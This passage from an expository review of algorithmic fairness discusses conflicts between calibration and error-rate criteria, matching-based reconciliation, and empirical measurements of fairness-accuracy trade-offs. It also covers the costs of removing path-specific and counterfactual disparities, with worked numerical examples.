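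Hedden could accept the judge's case without giving up calibration, because the scores satisfy it and only the labels based on them do not. Loi and Heitz reply that the labels are what affect the prisoners. The disagreement is partly about whether fairness applies to a prediction or to the decision that follows. Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, distinguishes these as predictive and allocative fairness. If calibration is required of predictions and equal error rates of decisions, both can sometimes be satisfied at once, as Reich and Vijaykumar showed for COMPAS.

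More recent work also questions the special status of calibration. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* argues that people do not usually regard a lack of calibration as unfair in ordinary settings such as hiring, and that we should not hold algorithms to a different standard. The argument covers only failures of calibration that result from different base rates. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a weaker condition, Spanning, which every calibrated score satisfies. Unlike calibration, Spanning is consistent with equalized odds outside trivial cases, but someone who thinks that Bob has a complaint would still have to check whether it protects him.

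### Comparing people who are alike

The arguments so far are for dropping or weakening one of the criteria. In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (2023), Beigang instead changes which people the criteria are applied to. Beigang borrows matching from causal inference, where researchers compare treated and untreated patients who are otherwise similar. An auditor selects members of the two groups who are alike on the relevant characteristics, then compares error rates and predictive values.

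The example with scores of 0.2 and 0.8 shows why this can work. Suppose the score captures everything relevant. Matching gives the second group the same mix of scores as the first, half at each level. Both groups then have a base rate of 50%, false positive and false negative rates of 20%, and positive predictions that are right 80% of the time. With equal base rates, equalized odds and predictive parity no longer conflict, and the predictor and its accuracy are unchanged.

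Matching works only if the groups contain comparable people. In Hedden's rooms, no coin in room A has the same label as any coin in room B, so an exact comparison is impossible even though the predictor is fair.

Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024) tried the idea on the Broward County data in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*. In one test, they drew 1,000 pairs, each with one Black and one white defendant of the same sex and age, with the same charge and number of prior convictions. The table gives the differences, in percentage points, between the Black and white defendants.

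| | All 8,732 records | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Share rated higher risk | 24.1 | 9.1 |
| False positive rate | 22.4 | 8.4 |
| False negative rate | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Positive predictions that are right | 5.1 | 2.6 |

Matching removed more than half of the difference in error rates and brought the criteria closer together but did not reconcile them. Black defendants still had the higher false positive rate in every dataset that Honenberger and colleagues built. The remaining gap could reflect bias in COMPAS, or differences between paired defendants that are missing from the records. The matched sample also differs from the county's defendants. About 51% of the people in the sample had no prior convictions, compared with 29% of the full set, and some records appear up to seven times.

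A practical test cannot settle which characteristics are relevant. If an auditor matches defendants on prior convictions, a disparity that arises through convictions no longer counts against the tool. At Berkeley, matching applicants on department is right only if department choice is a permissible pathway for a disparity. Plečko and Bareinboim require the same judgement when they ask which causal paths may remain. If an auditor matches on everything a race-blind model uses, matched people from both groups will automatically receive the same predictions, however the model's inputs came about.

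Beigang's proposal therefore resolves the conflict only for people who already agree on which differences between groups are relevant. Someone who thinks that biased policing produced the difference in prior convictions would not match people on prior convictions. The matched groups could then have different base rates again, and if they did, any imperfect tool that satisfies predictive parity would have different error rates for each group.

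## How large the accuracy loss is when measured

People who disagree about which criterion fairness requires can still measure how much each one reduces accuracy. No study measures the excess loss directly, because nobody knows the unconstrained optimum for real data. Researchers instead compare an ordinary model with a fairer one. The differences they report range from nothing to more than 15 percentage points. Much of that range comes from their choices of criterion, baseline and accuracy measure.

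### Four public programmes

The best-known finding of almost no accuracy loss comes from *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020). It covers four programmes that can each help only a limited number of people or places. Three were projects with government agencies. The data for the fourth are public and come from DonorsChoose, a charity through which US teachers raise money for classroom projects.

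| Programme | Outcome predicted | Base rate | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 12% | 500 | Race |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | Violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Neighbourhood income |
| Dropout prevention, El Salvador | Student does not return next year | 25% | 10,000 | Age relative to school grade |
| Help for DonorsChoose projects | Project not fully funded in four months | 24% | 1,000 | School poverty |

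Their fairness criterion was equal opportunity, which they call equal recall. It requires a programme to reach the same share of people in need in each group. They measured accuracy as precision among the top k, the share of the k cases on the list that turn out to have the outcome. They gave each group its own cutoff, chosen to equalise recall while keeping the list the same length, and then tested those cutoffs on data from a later period.

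Before the adjustment, all four programmes had large disparities. In Kansas, recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, and the adjustment made recall nearly equal for the two groups. Precision changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any programme, and none of the changes was statistically significant (p-values between 0.47 and 0.84). The size of these changes is more informative than the p-values, because a high p-value can mean that the test was too weak to detect a loss.

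Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because the lists were short. People just above and below a high cutoff have similar risks, so swapping them changes precision little. Suppose a programme with 500 places replaces 50 people who each have a 52% chance of the outcome with 50 people who each have a 48% chance. It loses two correct selections on average, or 0.4 points of precision. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses where a programme can help more people, or where the features predict the outcome much less accurately for one group. In the Kansas data, however, precision barely changed at any list length they tried.

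A short list also makes equal recall easier to achieve. El Salvador's programme chose from about 300,000 students a year, of whom roughly 75,000 would not return, so its 10,000 places could reach at most 13% of them. A perfect predictor could fill the list with future dropouts from either group in any proportion, and so could equalize recall without selecting any student who would have returned. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also held the number of people selected fixed in Broward County, but their 9% is a relative rise in violent crime, so it cannot be compared with a one-point change in precision.

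### Property taxes

Accuracy and fairness can also improve together. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied 26 million home sales in 2,844 US counties. Counties tax homes in proportion to their assessed value, an estimate of the market price. Assessors tend to value cheap homes too high and expensive homes too low, so owners of cheap homes pay tax at a higher effective rate. Economists call such a tax regressive, and in this study a less regressive assessment is a fairer one.

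One of the study's measures of regressivity divides the average ratio of assessment to price by the ratio of total assessments to total prices. A value above 1.03 counts as regressive. Suppose a home that sells for $100,000 is assessed at $120,000, and one that sells for $500,000 is assessed at $450,000. The two ratios are 1.2 and 0.9, which average 1.05, and the ratio of the totals is 0.95, so the measure is 1.11. The average percentage error, the study's main accuracy measure, is 15%. Halving both errors lowers the average error to 7.5% and the regressivity measure to 1.05.

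In the first experiment, Smith and colleagues trained two models for each of 2,059 counties. One used three property features, such as floor area and year built, and the other used up to 12 more. The extra features significantly changed both accuracy and fairness in 908 counties, and improved both in 907 of them. The paper's figure of "more than 99%" is a share of these 908 counties, not of all 2,059. In the second experiment, they added neighbourhood census data to models based on counties' existing assessments. Of the 238 counties with significant changes, 229 improved on both measures and nine improved on one and worsened on the other.

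These results are consistent with the theorems, which compare predictors that use the same features. Adding a feature can lower the loss of the unconstrained optimum, and neither experiment imposed a fairness condition. The first experiment also started from a deliberately sparse model, which was probably far from the Pareto frontier.

Adding census data improved accuracy most for the cheapest and most expensive fifths of homes, where the old models had been least accurate. A model with little information about a home predicts a value close to the county average, which is too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. With more information, its predictions vary more from home to home.

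The accuracy loss also depends on the fairness criterion. Assessing every home at its sale price would be perfectly accurate and perfectly proportional. Demographic parity between cheap and expensive homes would require giving both the same assessments, which no accurate model could do.

Even with this criterion, a gain in accuracy can make the tax less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct real mistakes, but they mostly lower the tax on expensive homes. Smith and colleagues caution that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already work close to the frontier.

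### Equally accurate models with different gaps

A firm may be able to reduce a group gap by choosing a different model, without adding new features. Many models can be equally accurate but make different predictions about individuals, which is called model multiplicity. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people each, with 50 positives in one and 40 in the other. Each of the three models below makes 20 mistakes in each group, so all are 80% accurate.

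| | False positives and false negatives, first group | False positives and false negatives, second group | People flagged | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 15 and 5 | 5 and 15 | 60 and 30 | 30 points |
| Model 2 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 50 and 40 | 10 points |
| Model 3 | 5 and 15 | 10 and 10 | 40 and 40 | 0 |

A firm using model 1 could switch to model 3 and satisfy demographic parity with no loss of accuracy. This is consistent with Zhao and Gordon's bound, which with these base rates requires the two groups' error rates to add up to at least 10 points. Here they add up to 40. There are fewer such choices as models become more accurate, because only one set of predictions is 100% accurate, and it has a demographic parity gap of 10 points.

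The example doesn't show that a firm could find model 3 using the features it has. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), which bases a legal argument on multiplicity, argues that with some effort a firm can almost certainly find a model with a smaller disparity than its current one, though finding the one with the smallest possible disparity is hard.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured how much retraining alone can change accuracy and the gap in selection rates. They trained about four million models on income, employment and mortgage data, repeating the same training procedures on different random parts of the data. The largest and smallest gaps often differed by about 20%, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5%. The main exception was random forests (models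 that average many decision trees) on the mortgage data, where choosing the model with the smallest gap could lower accuracy by about 5%.

After the search had covered about 60 models, each additional one reduced the expected gap by only hundredths of a percent. The models were trained on samples of 3,000 records, and Hays and colleagues expect models to vary less when trained on the much larger datasets that lenders use. If a firm picks the best of many models on a small test set, the gap will probably be wider once the model is in use, because some of its apparent advantage is luck.

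### Bias, variance and noise

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) uses three sources of error to explain why a model makes more mistakes for one group than another. One of these sources is variation between retrained models.

- Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor makes with the available features.
- Bias is the error that arises because the typical model, averaged over many possible training samples, differs from that best predictor. The word has its statistical meaning here and does not refer to prejudice.
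- Variance is the error that arises because a model trained on one particular sample differs from the typical model.

For squared error, each group's total is the sum of the three parts, so the difference between groups is the sum of the differences in each part. Error rates split similarly, but some of the terms are weighted. Suppose the errors are as follows.

| Source | First group | Second group | What reduces it |
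|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 10 | 12 | New features |
| Bias | 1 | 2 | A more flexible model |
| Variance | 2 | 8 | More training data |
| Total | 13 | 22 | |

With enough data the variance disappears, and the difference between the groups falls from 9 to 3. A more flexible model could reduce it to 2. Chen and colleagues prove that nobody can remove the rest without new information or a worse-than-optimal model. A fairness constraint produces such a model, typically by raising the first group's error. It therefore makes sense only when no remedies that sacrifice less accuracy are left.

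More data can also widen the difference in error between groups. If one group has noise of 15 and variance of 1, and the other has noise of 10 and variance of 6, both have a total error of 16. If more data then removes the variance, the errors become 15 and 10.

Chen and colleagues used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced the difference in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. They estimated that unlimited data would still leave a difference of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. Among managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. The recorded features may explain male managers' pay better than female managers' pay, in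 which case finer job categories could help more than extra records.

They also predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. More data reduced some, but not all, of the differences between groups.

A firm can estimate variance by retraining on different samples. Separating bias from noise is harder because both depend on the best possible predictor. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that researchers usually don't have that predictor, so they often can't estimate bias or noise directly. The firm may therefore not know whether a better model would close the remaining difference in error. The method also addresses only differences in error, so it can't achieve demographic parity when base rates differ.

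### Comparing methods on equal terms

Some methods for imposing a fairness condition alter the training data, some alter the training process, and post-processing leaves the model unchanged but sets a separate threshold for each group. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) compared all three kinds using 11,000 models and six datasets. They used equalized odds as the fairness criterion and measured accuracy as the share of correct predictions.

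Cruz and Hardt identify two mistakes in earlier comparisons. Researchers had compared methods built on different underlying models, and they had compared methods that meet the fairness criterion exactly with methods that meet it only roughly. Suppose an ordinary model is right 80% of the time, and group thresholds that exactly equalize its error rates lower this to 76%. A rival method is right 78% of the time, with error rates that differ by 5 points, so it appears to lose only 2 points of accuracy. But if the rival's thresholds were reset to maximize accuracy with no constraint, it might reach 82%. Its loss would then also be 4 points, even though its error rates are only roughly equal. Cruz and Hardt call this resetting "unprocessing" and applied it to every model before comparing them.

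They then took the most accurate model for each task and varied its decision threshold for each group. Within the margin of error, no other method was more accurate at any level of fairness. A trade-off remained, since the most accurate models had large differences in error rates between groups. Its size depended on the number of groups. For income prediction, the most accurate model's largest difference was 38 points with four racial groups and 16 points with two.

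Some fairness methods produced more accurate models than ordinary training did. Cruz and Hardt note that one of these methods took about ten times as long to train, so the gain may have come from extra computation rather than the fairness condition.

Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, report a less favourable result for post-processing. They trained a neural network to transform the features so that more people lie close to the decision boundary of the fairest classifier. Applying group thresholds after this transformation gave a better trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity than ordinary post-processing did.

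The two results can both be right. Group thresholds are close to optimal when the underlying scores are close to optimal, and Cruz and Hardt think their best models' scores nearly were on tabular data. When the scores are worse, a different training method can help more. The studies also used different criteria.

### The newest benchmarks

Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, tested seven fairness methods on 44 datasets. Varying the protected attribute gave 136 cases, and five repetitions of each brought the total to 5,440 models, including baselines. In many runs, the accuracy and fairness scores were within 0.01 of those of an ordinary logistic regression. This is weak evidence that fairness requires little loss of accuracy, because a method that barely changes the predictions also leaves the disparity in place. A sizable portion of the runs changed the scores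 more, and these typically showed the familiar trade-off between accuracy and fairness. No method was consistently the best.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports the largest accuracy losses from a fairness condition alone. It applied one post-processing tool to eight prediction tasks. On data about law students, demographic parity reduced the group gap by 96% to 97% for three types of model, but accuracy fell by 15.9 points for one, 14.8 for another and 1.0 for the third.

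These figures overstate the accuracy lost to parity, or at least combine it with the effect of a change in goal. The ordinary models used the default threshold, whereas the tool chose thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positives and negatives that a model gets right. If 90% of students pass an exam, predicting that everyone passes is 90% accurate but has a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Switching from one goal to the other can therefore lower ordinary accuracy by many points even without a fairness condition. On one set of loans, the change raised the share of borrowers predicted to default from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, although only 20% defaulted. Narla acknowledges that separating the two effects would require an unconstrained model with the same goal, which the study did not include.

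Very small groups can also distort the fairness side of a comparison. Narla's test data for COMPAS included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. For one model, the largest difference in error rates between racial groups was 100 percentage points. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 people reduced the difference to 30 percentage points.

A weak baseline can also make a method look better than it is. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) reports that its method beat a standard baseline called Fairea in 79.9% of cases. According to Defrance and colleagues, Fairea represents the worst possible trade-off, because it flips predictions at random until the disparity shrinks. Suppose a model is 80% accurate and has a group gap of 20 points. Flipping a random quarter of its predictions halves the gap and lowers accuracy to 65%. A method that reaches the same gap with 75% accuracy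 beats this baseline by 10 points but is still 5 points less accurate than the original model.

Other studies add requirements. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) reports a fall in accuracy from 80% to 51% on census income data, but its model also had to satisfy differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) required demographic parity, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates and predictive parity at once, each within 5 points. Even its idealized reference method lost accuracy on both COMPAS and census income data.

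### Criteria, baselines and results

The smallest losses come from studies that used equal recall or regressivity as the criterion, or that started from a model that could still be improved. The largest loss comes from a comparison that imposed demographic parity but also changed the model's goal. All the studies in the table measured accuracy against recorded outcomes, and testing on less biased labels can turn a loss into a gain.

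| Study | Criterion | Baseline | Accuracy measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodolfa and colleagues | Equal recall | Models without group cutoffs | Precision among the top k | No change above 1 point |
| Smith and colleagues, more property features | Less regressive assessments | Model with three property features | Average percentage error | Both improved in 907 of 908 counties with significant changes |
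| Smith and colleagues, census data | Less regressive assessments | Model using existing assessments | Average percentage error | Both improved in 229 of 238 counties with significant changes |
| Hays and colleagues | Smaller gap in selection rates | Other models from the same training procedure | Share correct | Gap varied by about 20%, accuracy usually by less than 5% |
| Chen and colleagues, income data | Equal false negative rates | Same type of model with a tenth of the data | False negative rate | Difference between groups fell by 40%, and errors fell too |
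| Cruz and Hardt | Equalized odds | Most accurate model, with thresholds set freely | Share correct | A trade-off, with no method better than group thresholds |
| Sakata and Fukuchi | Demographic parity | Ordinary post-processing | Share correct | A trade-off, smaller with specially trained features |
| Simson and colleagues | Equalized odds and demographic parity | Ordinary logistic regression | Balanced accuracy and F1, a score combining precision and recall | Many changes of 0.01 or less, and a trade-off in a sizable portion of runs |
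| Narla, law student data | Demographic parity | Default threshold, with a different goal | Share correct | Losses of 1.0 to 15.9 points |

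## What it costs to remove a mediated disparity

Most estimates of accuracy loss are for a whole criterion, such as demographic parity. A designer who objects to only part of a group gap needs to know how much accuracy is lost by closing one causal path and leaving the others open. Plečko and Bareinboim show how to measure this in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*. On all three datasets they analysed, removing the mediated effect reduced accuracy more than removing any other effect. How much accuracy must be lost depends on what "removing" an effect means, because some methods also discard information unrelated to group membership.

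### Splitting the loss by path

The method builds on the rule for permissible paths, under which a forbidden effect must be zero in the predictions and a permissible effect must be as large as in the real outcome. For a set F of forbidden effects, let Ŷ_F be the predictor with the lowest expected loss among those that obey this rule. The direct (D), mediated (M) and spurious (S) effects give eight possible sets. The empty set (∅) gives the unconstrained optimum, and the full set makes the groups' average predictions equal.

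The path-specific excess loss of enlarging the set from F to F′ is the resulting change in expected loss:

PSEL(F → F′) = E[L(Ŷ_F′, Y)] − E[L(Ŷ_F, Y)].

If the designer closes the paths one at a time, these losses add up to the total:

PSEL(∅ → D,M,S) = PSEL(∅ → D) + PSEL(D → D,M) + PSEL(D,M → D,M,S).

The sum telescopes because the loss of each intermediate predictor appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total is the same for all six orders of closing the paths, but a path's excess loss may differ from one order to another. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore average each path's excess loss over the six orders. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players according to what each one adds. They average the change in the group gap in the same way. They then divide a path's average gap reduction by its average excess loss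 to get the causal fairness/utility ratio, which measures how much the gap shrinks per unit of accuracy lost.

The eight predictors are neural networks trained with a penalty for violating the rule. The penalty is set to the smallest value found at which statistical tests on separate data no longer detect a violation. A path therefore counts as "closed" when its remaining effect is too small to detect. With little data, the tests miss larger violations, so the penalty may be too weak and the measured loss too low.

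### Results on three datasets

For the COMPAS and credit data, Plečko and Bareinboim measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). For the salaries of US government employees, they used the root mean squared error of the logarithm of pay.

| Data | Excess loss, direct | Excess loss, mediated | Excess loss, spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | Almost none | About 12% of AUROC | 6% of AUROC |
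| UCI Credit (card defaults), by sex | Not distinguishable from zero | 5% of AUROC | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Census salaries, by sex | Smaller than mediated | Largest of the three | Smaller than mediated |

These losses are large for COMPAS. A random ranking has an AUROC of 50%, and the model that Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained on records from the same county reached 75% for violent re-offending.

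In the COMPAS data, removing the mediated effect reduced the group gap by 5 percentage points, and removing the spurious effect reduced it by 3. The spurious effect had the slightly better ratio, about 0.5 against 0.4. In the credit data, where the mediators are education, marital status, employment and financial history, removing the mediated effect lowered AUROC by 5% and reduced the gap by only 1.5 points. In the salary data, the direct effect had the best ratio.

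Plečko and Bareinboim add an imagined decision to each analysis. The government closes only the direct path, a team advising the court proposes closing the direct and spurious paths, and the bank closes none. All three leave the mediated path open. The bank leaves it open because the mediators reflect how customers spend, which is a judgement about permissibility, not cost.

The ratio is unreliable when the excess loss, its denominator, is close to zero, because small errors in the excess loss then change the ratio greatly. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) computed the ratio for deaths among 299 heart-failure patients, with sex as the protected attribute. The ratio for the spurious path was positive with an expert's causal diagram but negative with one inferred from the data, and the margins of error were wide.

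### A linear example

A small linear model shows why removing a mediated effect reduces accuracy. Plečko and Bareinboim also begin with one, but their printed formula for closing both paths treats the attribute and the mediator as uncorrelated, which makes one term half as large as it should be. Their formulas for the ratios also contain errors. The numbers below come from a calculation separate from theirs.

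Let A be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let

W = 2A + e₁ and Y = A + W + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are independent random terms with mean 0 and variance 1. The direct effect of A is 1, the mediated effect is 2, and there is no confounding. Predictors may include a constant, which is chosen to minimize the error.

Nobody can predict e₂, so every predictor has a mean squared error of at least 1. Anything else a predictor leaves out adds its variance to the error. Since A has a variance of 1/4, leaving out an effect of size k adds k²/4. Leaving out e₁, the part of the mediator unrelated to the group, adds 1.

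| What the designer does | Predictor | Error | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A + W | 1 | 3 |
| Drops A and refits the model | 1.25W + 0.25 | 1.125 | 2.5 |
| Closes the direct path, keeping W's coefficient at 1 | W + 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Closes the mediated path by subtracting A's effect from W | A + (W − 2A) + 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Closes the mediated path by discarding W | A + 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Closes both paths by subtracting | (W − 2A) + 1.5 | 3.25 | 0 |
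| Closes both paths by discarding W | 1.5 | 4.25 | 0 |

Dropping A produces an excess loss of only 0.125 because W carries some of the same information. People with a high W are more likely to be in group 1, so the refitted model raises W's coefficient from 1 to 1.25. Dropping A removes the direct effect, but the larger coefficient increases the mediated effect from 2 to 2.5. Plečko and Bareinboim's rule forbids this increase, and keeping the mediated effect at 2 doubles the excess loss to 0.25.

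Subtracting and discarding leave the same gap, but discarding always adds one unit more error. That unit is the variance of e₁, which has the same distribution in both groups and so contributes nothing to the gap. If W is a measure of qualifications, discarding it means ignoring differences between people in the same group as well as the difference between groups.

The example also shows why the order matters. With subtraction, closing the direct path adds 0.25 to the loss if the designer closes it first and 1.25 if second. Closing the mediated path adds 1 if first and 2 if second. Both effects favour the same group, and the loss depends on the square of their sum, so each path adds more to the loss when it is closed second. Averaged over the two orders, the excess loss is 0.75 for the direct path and 1.5 for the mediated path.

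Closing the direct path narrows the gap by 1 and closing the mediated path narrows it by 2, so both have the same ratio, 4/3. In a linear model like this one, when the designer subtracts only the attribute's effects, a path's average excess loss is its effect times the total gap, divided by 4. The ratio is then 4 divided by the total gap for every path, so it gives no reason to close one path before another. If the designer discards W instead, the mediated path's average excess loss rises to 2.5 and its ratio falls to 0.8. The entire difference between the two ratios comes from e₁. A low ratio for a mediated path may therefore mean that the removal method adds avoidable loss, not that removing the disparity itself requires a large loss.

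### Three meanings of removal

Researchers have long disagreed about whether to subtract or discard. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, criticise two earlier approaches for losing information. Nabi and Shpitser's approach averages over the affected mediators' possible values, so it ignores a person's actual values. The approach of Kilbertus and colleagues chooses coefficients so that a problematic mediator cancels out of the prediction. In the linear example, both would amount to discarding W.

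Chiappa and Gillam instead replace each mediator with its counterfactual value. They work out the part of a person's mediator that the attribute does not explain, then recompute the mediator with the attribute set to a baseline along the unfair paths only. Suppose discrimination leaves women with two fewer years of experience, and each year of experience raises job grade by half a point. The method would treat a woman with three years of experience and a grade of 5 as if she had five years and a grade of 6. Her strengths relative to other women would still count, and so would any effect of sex on grade that the designer accepts.

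This method has to use the attribute to cancel its mediated effect. In the example, closing the mediated path by subtraction produces the predictor W − A + 1, which predicts one point less for members of group 1 than for members of group 0 with the same W. This formula has a direct effect of −1 and a mediated effect of +2, but the designer wanted +1 and 0, so the predictor fails Plečko and Bareinboim's rule. Yet a person's prediction would change by only 1 if they had belonged to the other group, which is the direct effect the designer meant to keep. The two tests disagree because the first measures how the prediction changes with A when W stays fixed, while the second measures how it changes for a person whose W changes along with A.

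A third approach limits only the average size of an effect. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, found the best predictor of this kind for squared error. Let f* be the unconstrained optimum and Θ the average size of the unfair effect in its predictions. Let D(x) measure how strongly a change in the predictions for people with features x changes that average effect. Then

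best fair predictor = f*(x) − Θ × D(x)/E[D²], and excess loss = Θ²/E[D²].

The formula makes the largest changes where D is largest, which is usually among people with rare combinations of features. For a direct effect, these people are members of group 1 whose mediators are typical of group 0. The changes average zero over the whole population.

In the linear example, with normally distributed random terms, E[D²] is about 111, so making the average direct effect zero adds only 0.009 to the prediction error, compared with 0.25 for the predictor W + 0.5. But the direct path stays largely open for most people. At W = 2, the average for group 1, members of the two groups still receive predictions that differ by 0.98. The average effect is zero because the formula greatly lowers predictions for the few members of group 1 with a very low W, by about 7 at W = −2. The group gap falls only from 3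 to 2.96, so nearly all of the direct effect has moved to the mediated path.

Plečko and Bareinboim's rule prevents that move because it also fixes the average size of the permissible effects. In this example, their rule brings the cost of closing the direct path back to 0.25. But the cost of closing the mediated path under their rule depends on the size of the attribute's effect on W. The table gives the error when the designer closes only the mediated path and may use any function of A and W, including nonlinear ones. The second column of errors is for a smaller effect, W = 0.2A + e₁.

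| Meaning of removal | Error if A raises W by 2 | Error if A raises W by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract A's effect from W | 2.00 | 1.01 |
| Set the average mediated effect to zero and keep the average direct effect | 2.04 | 1.50 |
| Discard W | 3.00 | 2.01 |

When A barely affects W, subtraction loses almost no accuracy because there is almost nothing to subtract. The average rule still loses 0.5. It requires predictions to stay the same on average if the mediator shifted while A stayed at 1, so the predictor can't use A to cancel the shift. When the shift is small, predictions can meet this requirement only if those for group 1 almost stop responding to W. Group 1 is half the population, so the predictor loses half of the information in e₁.

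When the shift is large, the average rule reduces accuracy less, but the best predictor that satisfies it behaves strangely. It predicts about 13 for a member of group 1 with W = −2, although the expected outcome is −1. Only about 3 in 100,000 members of group 1 have a W that low, so the overall error hardly changes. A designer would probably rule out such a predictor, for instance by requiring that predictions never fall as W rises, and would then lose more accuracy.

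These calculations suggest why closing the mediated path in the credit result reduced AUROC by 5% but narrowed the gap by only 1.5 points. Lowering one sex's scores by 1.5 points would hardly change how the model ranks borrowers, so most of the lost accuracy probably came from losing information in the financial records that predicts default among both men and women. One could check this by comparing the network with a model that corrects the same mediators for the effect of sex but keeps the rest of their information.

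### The minimum cost of counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness blocks both the direct and mediated paths. In *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved the minimum loss of accuracy this requires. They assume that a person's hidden background characteristics, U, are independent of the attribute, and that the person's group and features determine U exactly. Each person then has exactly one counterfactual twin, with the same U but in the other group.

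A counterfactually fair predictor must give both twins the same prediction. For squared error, the best shared prediction is the average of the twins' expected outcomes, weighted by the size of the groups. If group 1 makes up a share w of the population, and f₁(u) and f₀(u) are the expected outcomes for someone with background u in each group, then

minimum excess loss = w(1 − w) × E[(f₁(U) − f₀(U))²].

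In the linear example, the twins' expected outcomes always differ by 3, so the minimum added error is 1/4 × 9 = 2.25. For instance, a person in group 1 with W = 3 has an expected outcome of 4, and their twin, with W = 1, has an expected outcome of 1, so both receive a prediction of 2.5. The predictor that achieves this minimum is W − 2A + 1.5, which closes both paths by subtraction and has a total error of 3.25. Discarding W is also counterfactually fair, but it adds one unit more error than the theorem requires.

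For yes/no outcomes and cross-entropy loss (a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities), Zhou and colleagues found that removing the disparity increases the loss by at least the conditional mutual information I(A; Y | U), which is the information that a person's group A gives about the outcome Y when U is already known. This minimum is zero only if the group gives no information beyond U.

The best predictor uses A only to recover U, so its output depends on U alone. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* similarly describes counterfactual fairness as a filter on the information a predictor may use. In theory, a model trained directly on U, as Kusner and colleagues proposed, has the same optimum. But in simulations that supplied the true counterfactuals, averaging the twins' predictions gave a lower error than training on U. Because the optimum is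 the same, the difference must come from how well each model fitted a finite sample. A firm can also apply averaging to a model it already owns, which is a practical advantage.

Outside simulations, someone has to estimate the twin's features. Zhou and colleagues show that if these estimates are wrong by at most ε, and the optimal predictor changes by at most L for each unit of change in the features, then the twins' predictions differ by at most Lε on average.

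Under the same assumptions, demographic parity increases mean squared error by no more than counterfactual fairness does. The formula that Chzhen and colleagues proved for demographic parity has the same factor, w(1 − w), but multiplies it by the average squared difference between people who hold the same rank in their own groups, rather than between twins. Pairing by rank makes this average as small as possible, so pairing twins can't give a smaller one. The two increases are equal when twins always hold the same rank, as in the linear example, where both are 2.25.

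Demographic parity and counterfactual fairness differ most in how much they increase error when an ability helps people in one group and hurts people in the other. Suppose the unconstrained optimum is the predictor from the earlier talent example, which returns U for one group and −U for the other. It already satisfies demographic parity, so imposing that criterion adds no error. Counterfactual fairness requires averaging U and −U, so everyone gets a prediction of zero. If U has a variance of 1, this raises the squared error by 1.

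*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* compares the costs when U does not fully determine a person's features. In its example, a student's homework also depends on chance events, such as a distracting neighbour, which might have gone differently if the student had belonged to another group. Counterfactual fairness then requires demographic parity among people with the same hidden ability, which is stricter than demographic parity overall. The paper tested three methods on the law school data that Kusner and colleagues used, comparing Black and white students. The table gives results relative to a model with no fairness condition.

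| Method | Rise in root mean squared error | Counterfactual unfairness that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity overall | 5.2% | 8.8% |
| Demographic parity at each level of inferred ability | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| Prediction from inferred ability alone | 8.6% | 0.15% |

Moving from demographic parity to near counterfactual fairness barely increased the error. Discarding the students' other information increased the error much more and reduced unfairness only a little further.

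The order of these increases in error depends on there being no confounding. If an outcome depends only on age and one racial group is older than the other, demographic parity raises the squared error, but counterfactual fairness does not, because it lets the predictor use age in full.

### Are fairness and accuracy "almost always in tension"?

Plečko and Bareinboim conclude from their three datasets that, from a causal perspective, fairness and utility are "almost always in tension". Part of this follows from the definition of an optimum. For squared error, the unconstrained optimum reproduces the real effect along every path. If a path carries an effect, any predictor without that effect differs from the optimum and must have a higher expected loss. Only estimation error could make a dataset appear to show otherwise. Removing the direct effect in the COMPAS and credit data barely increased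 the loss, but that effect was close to zero in both.

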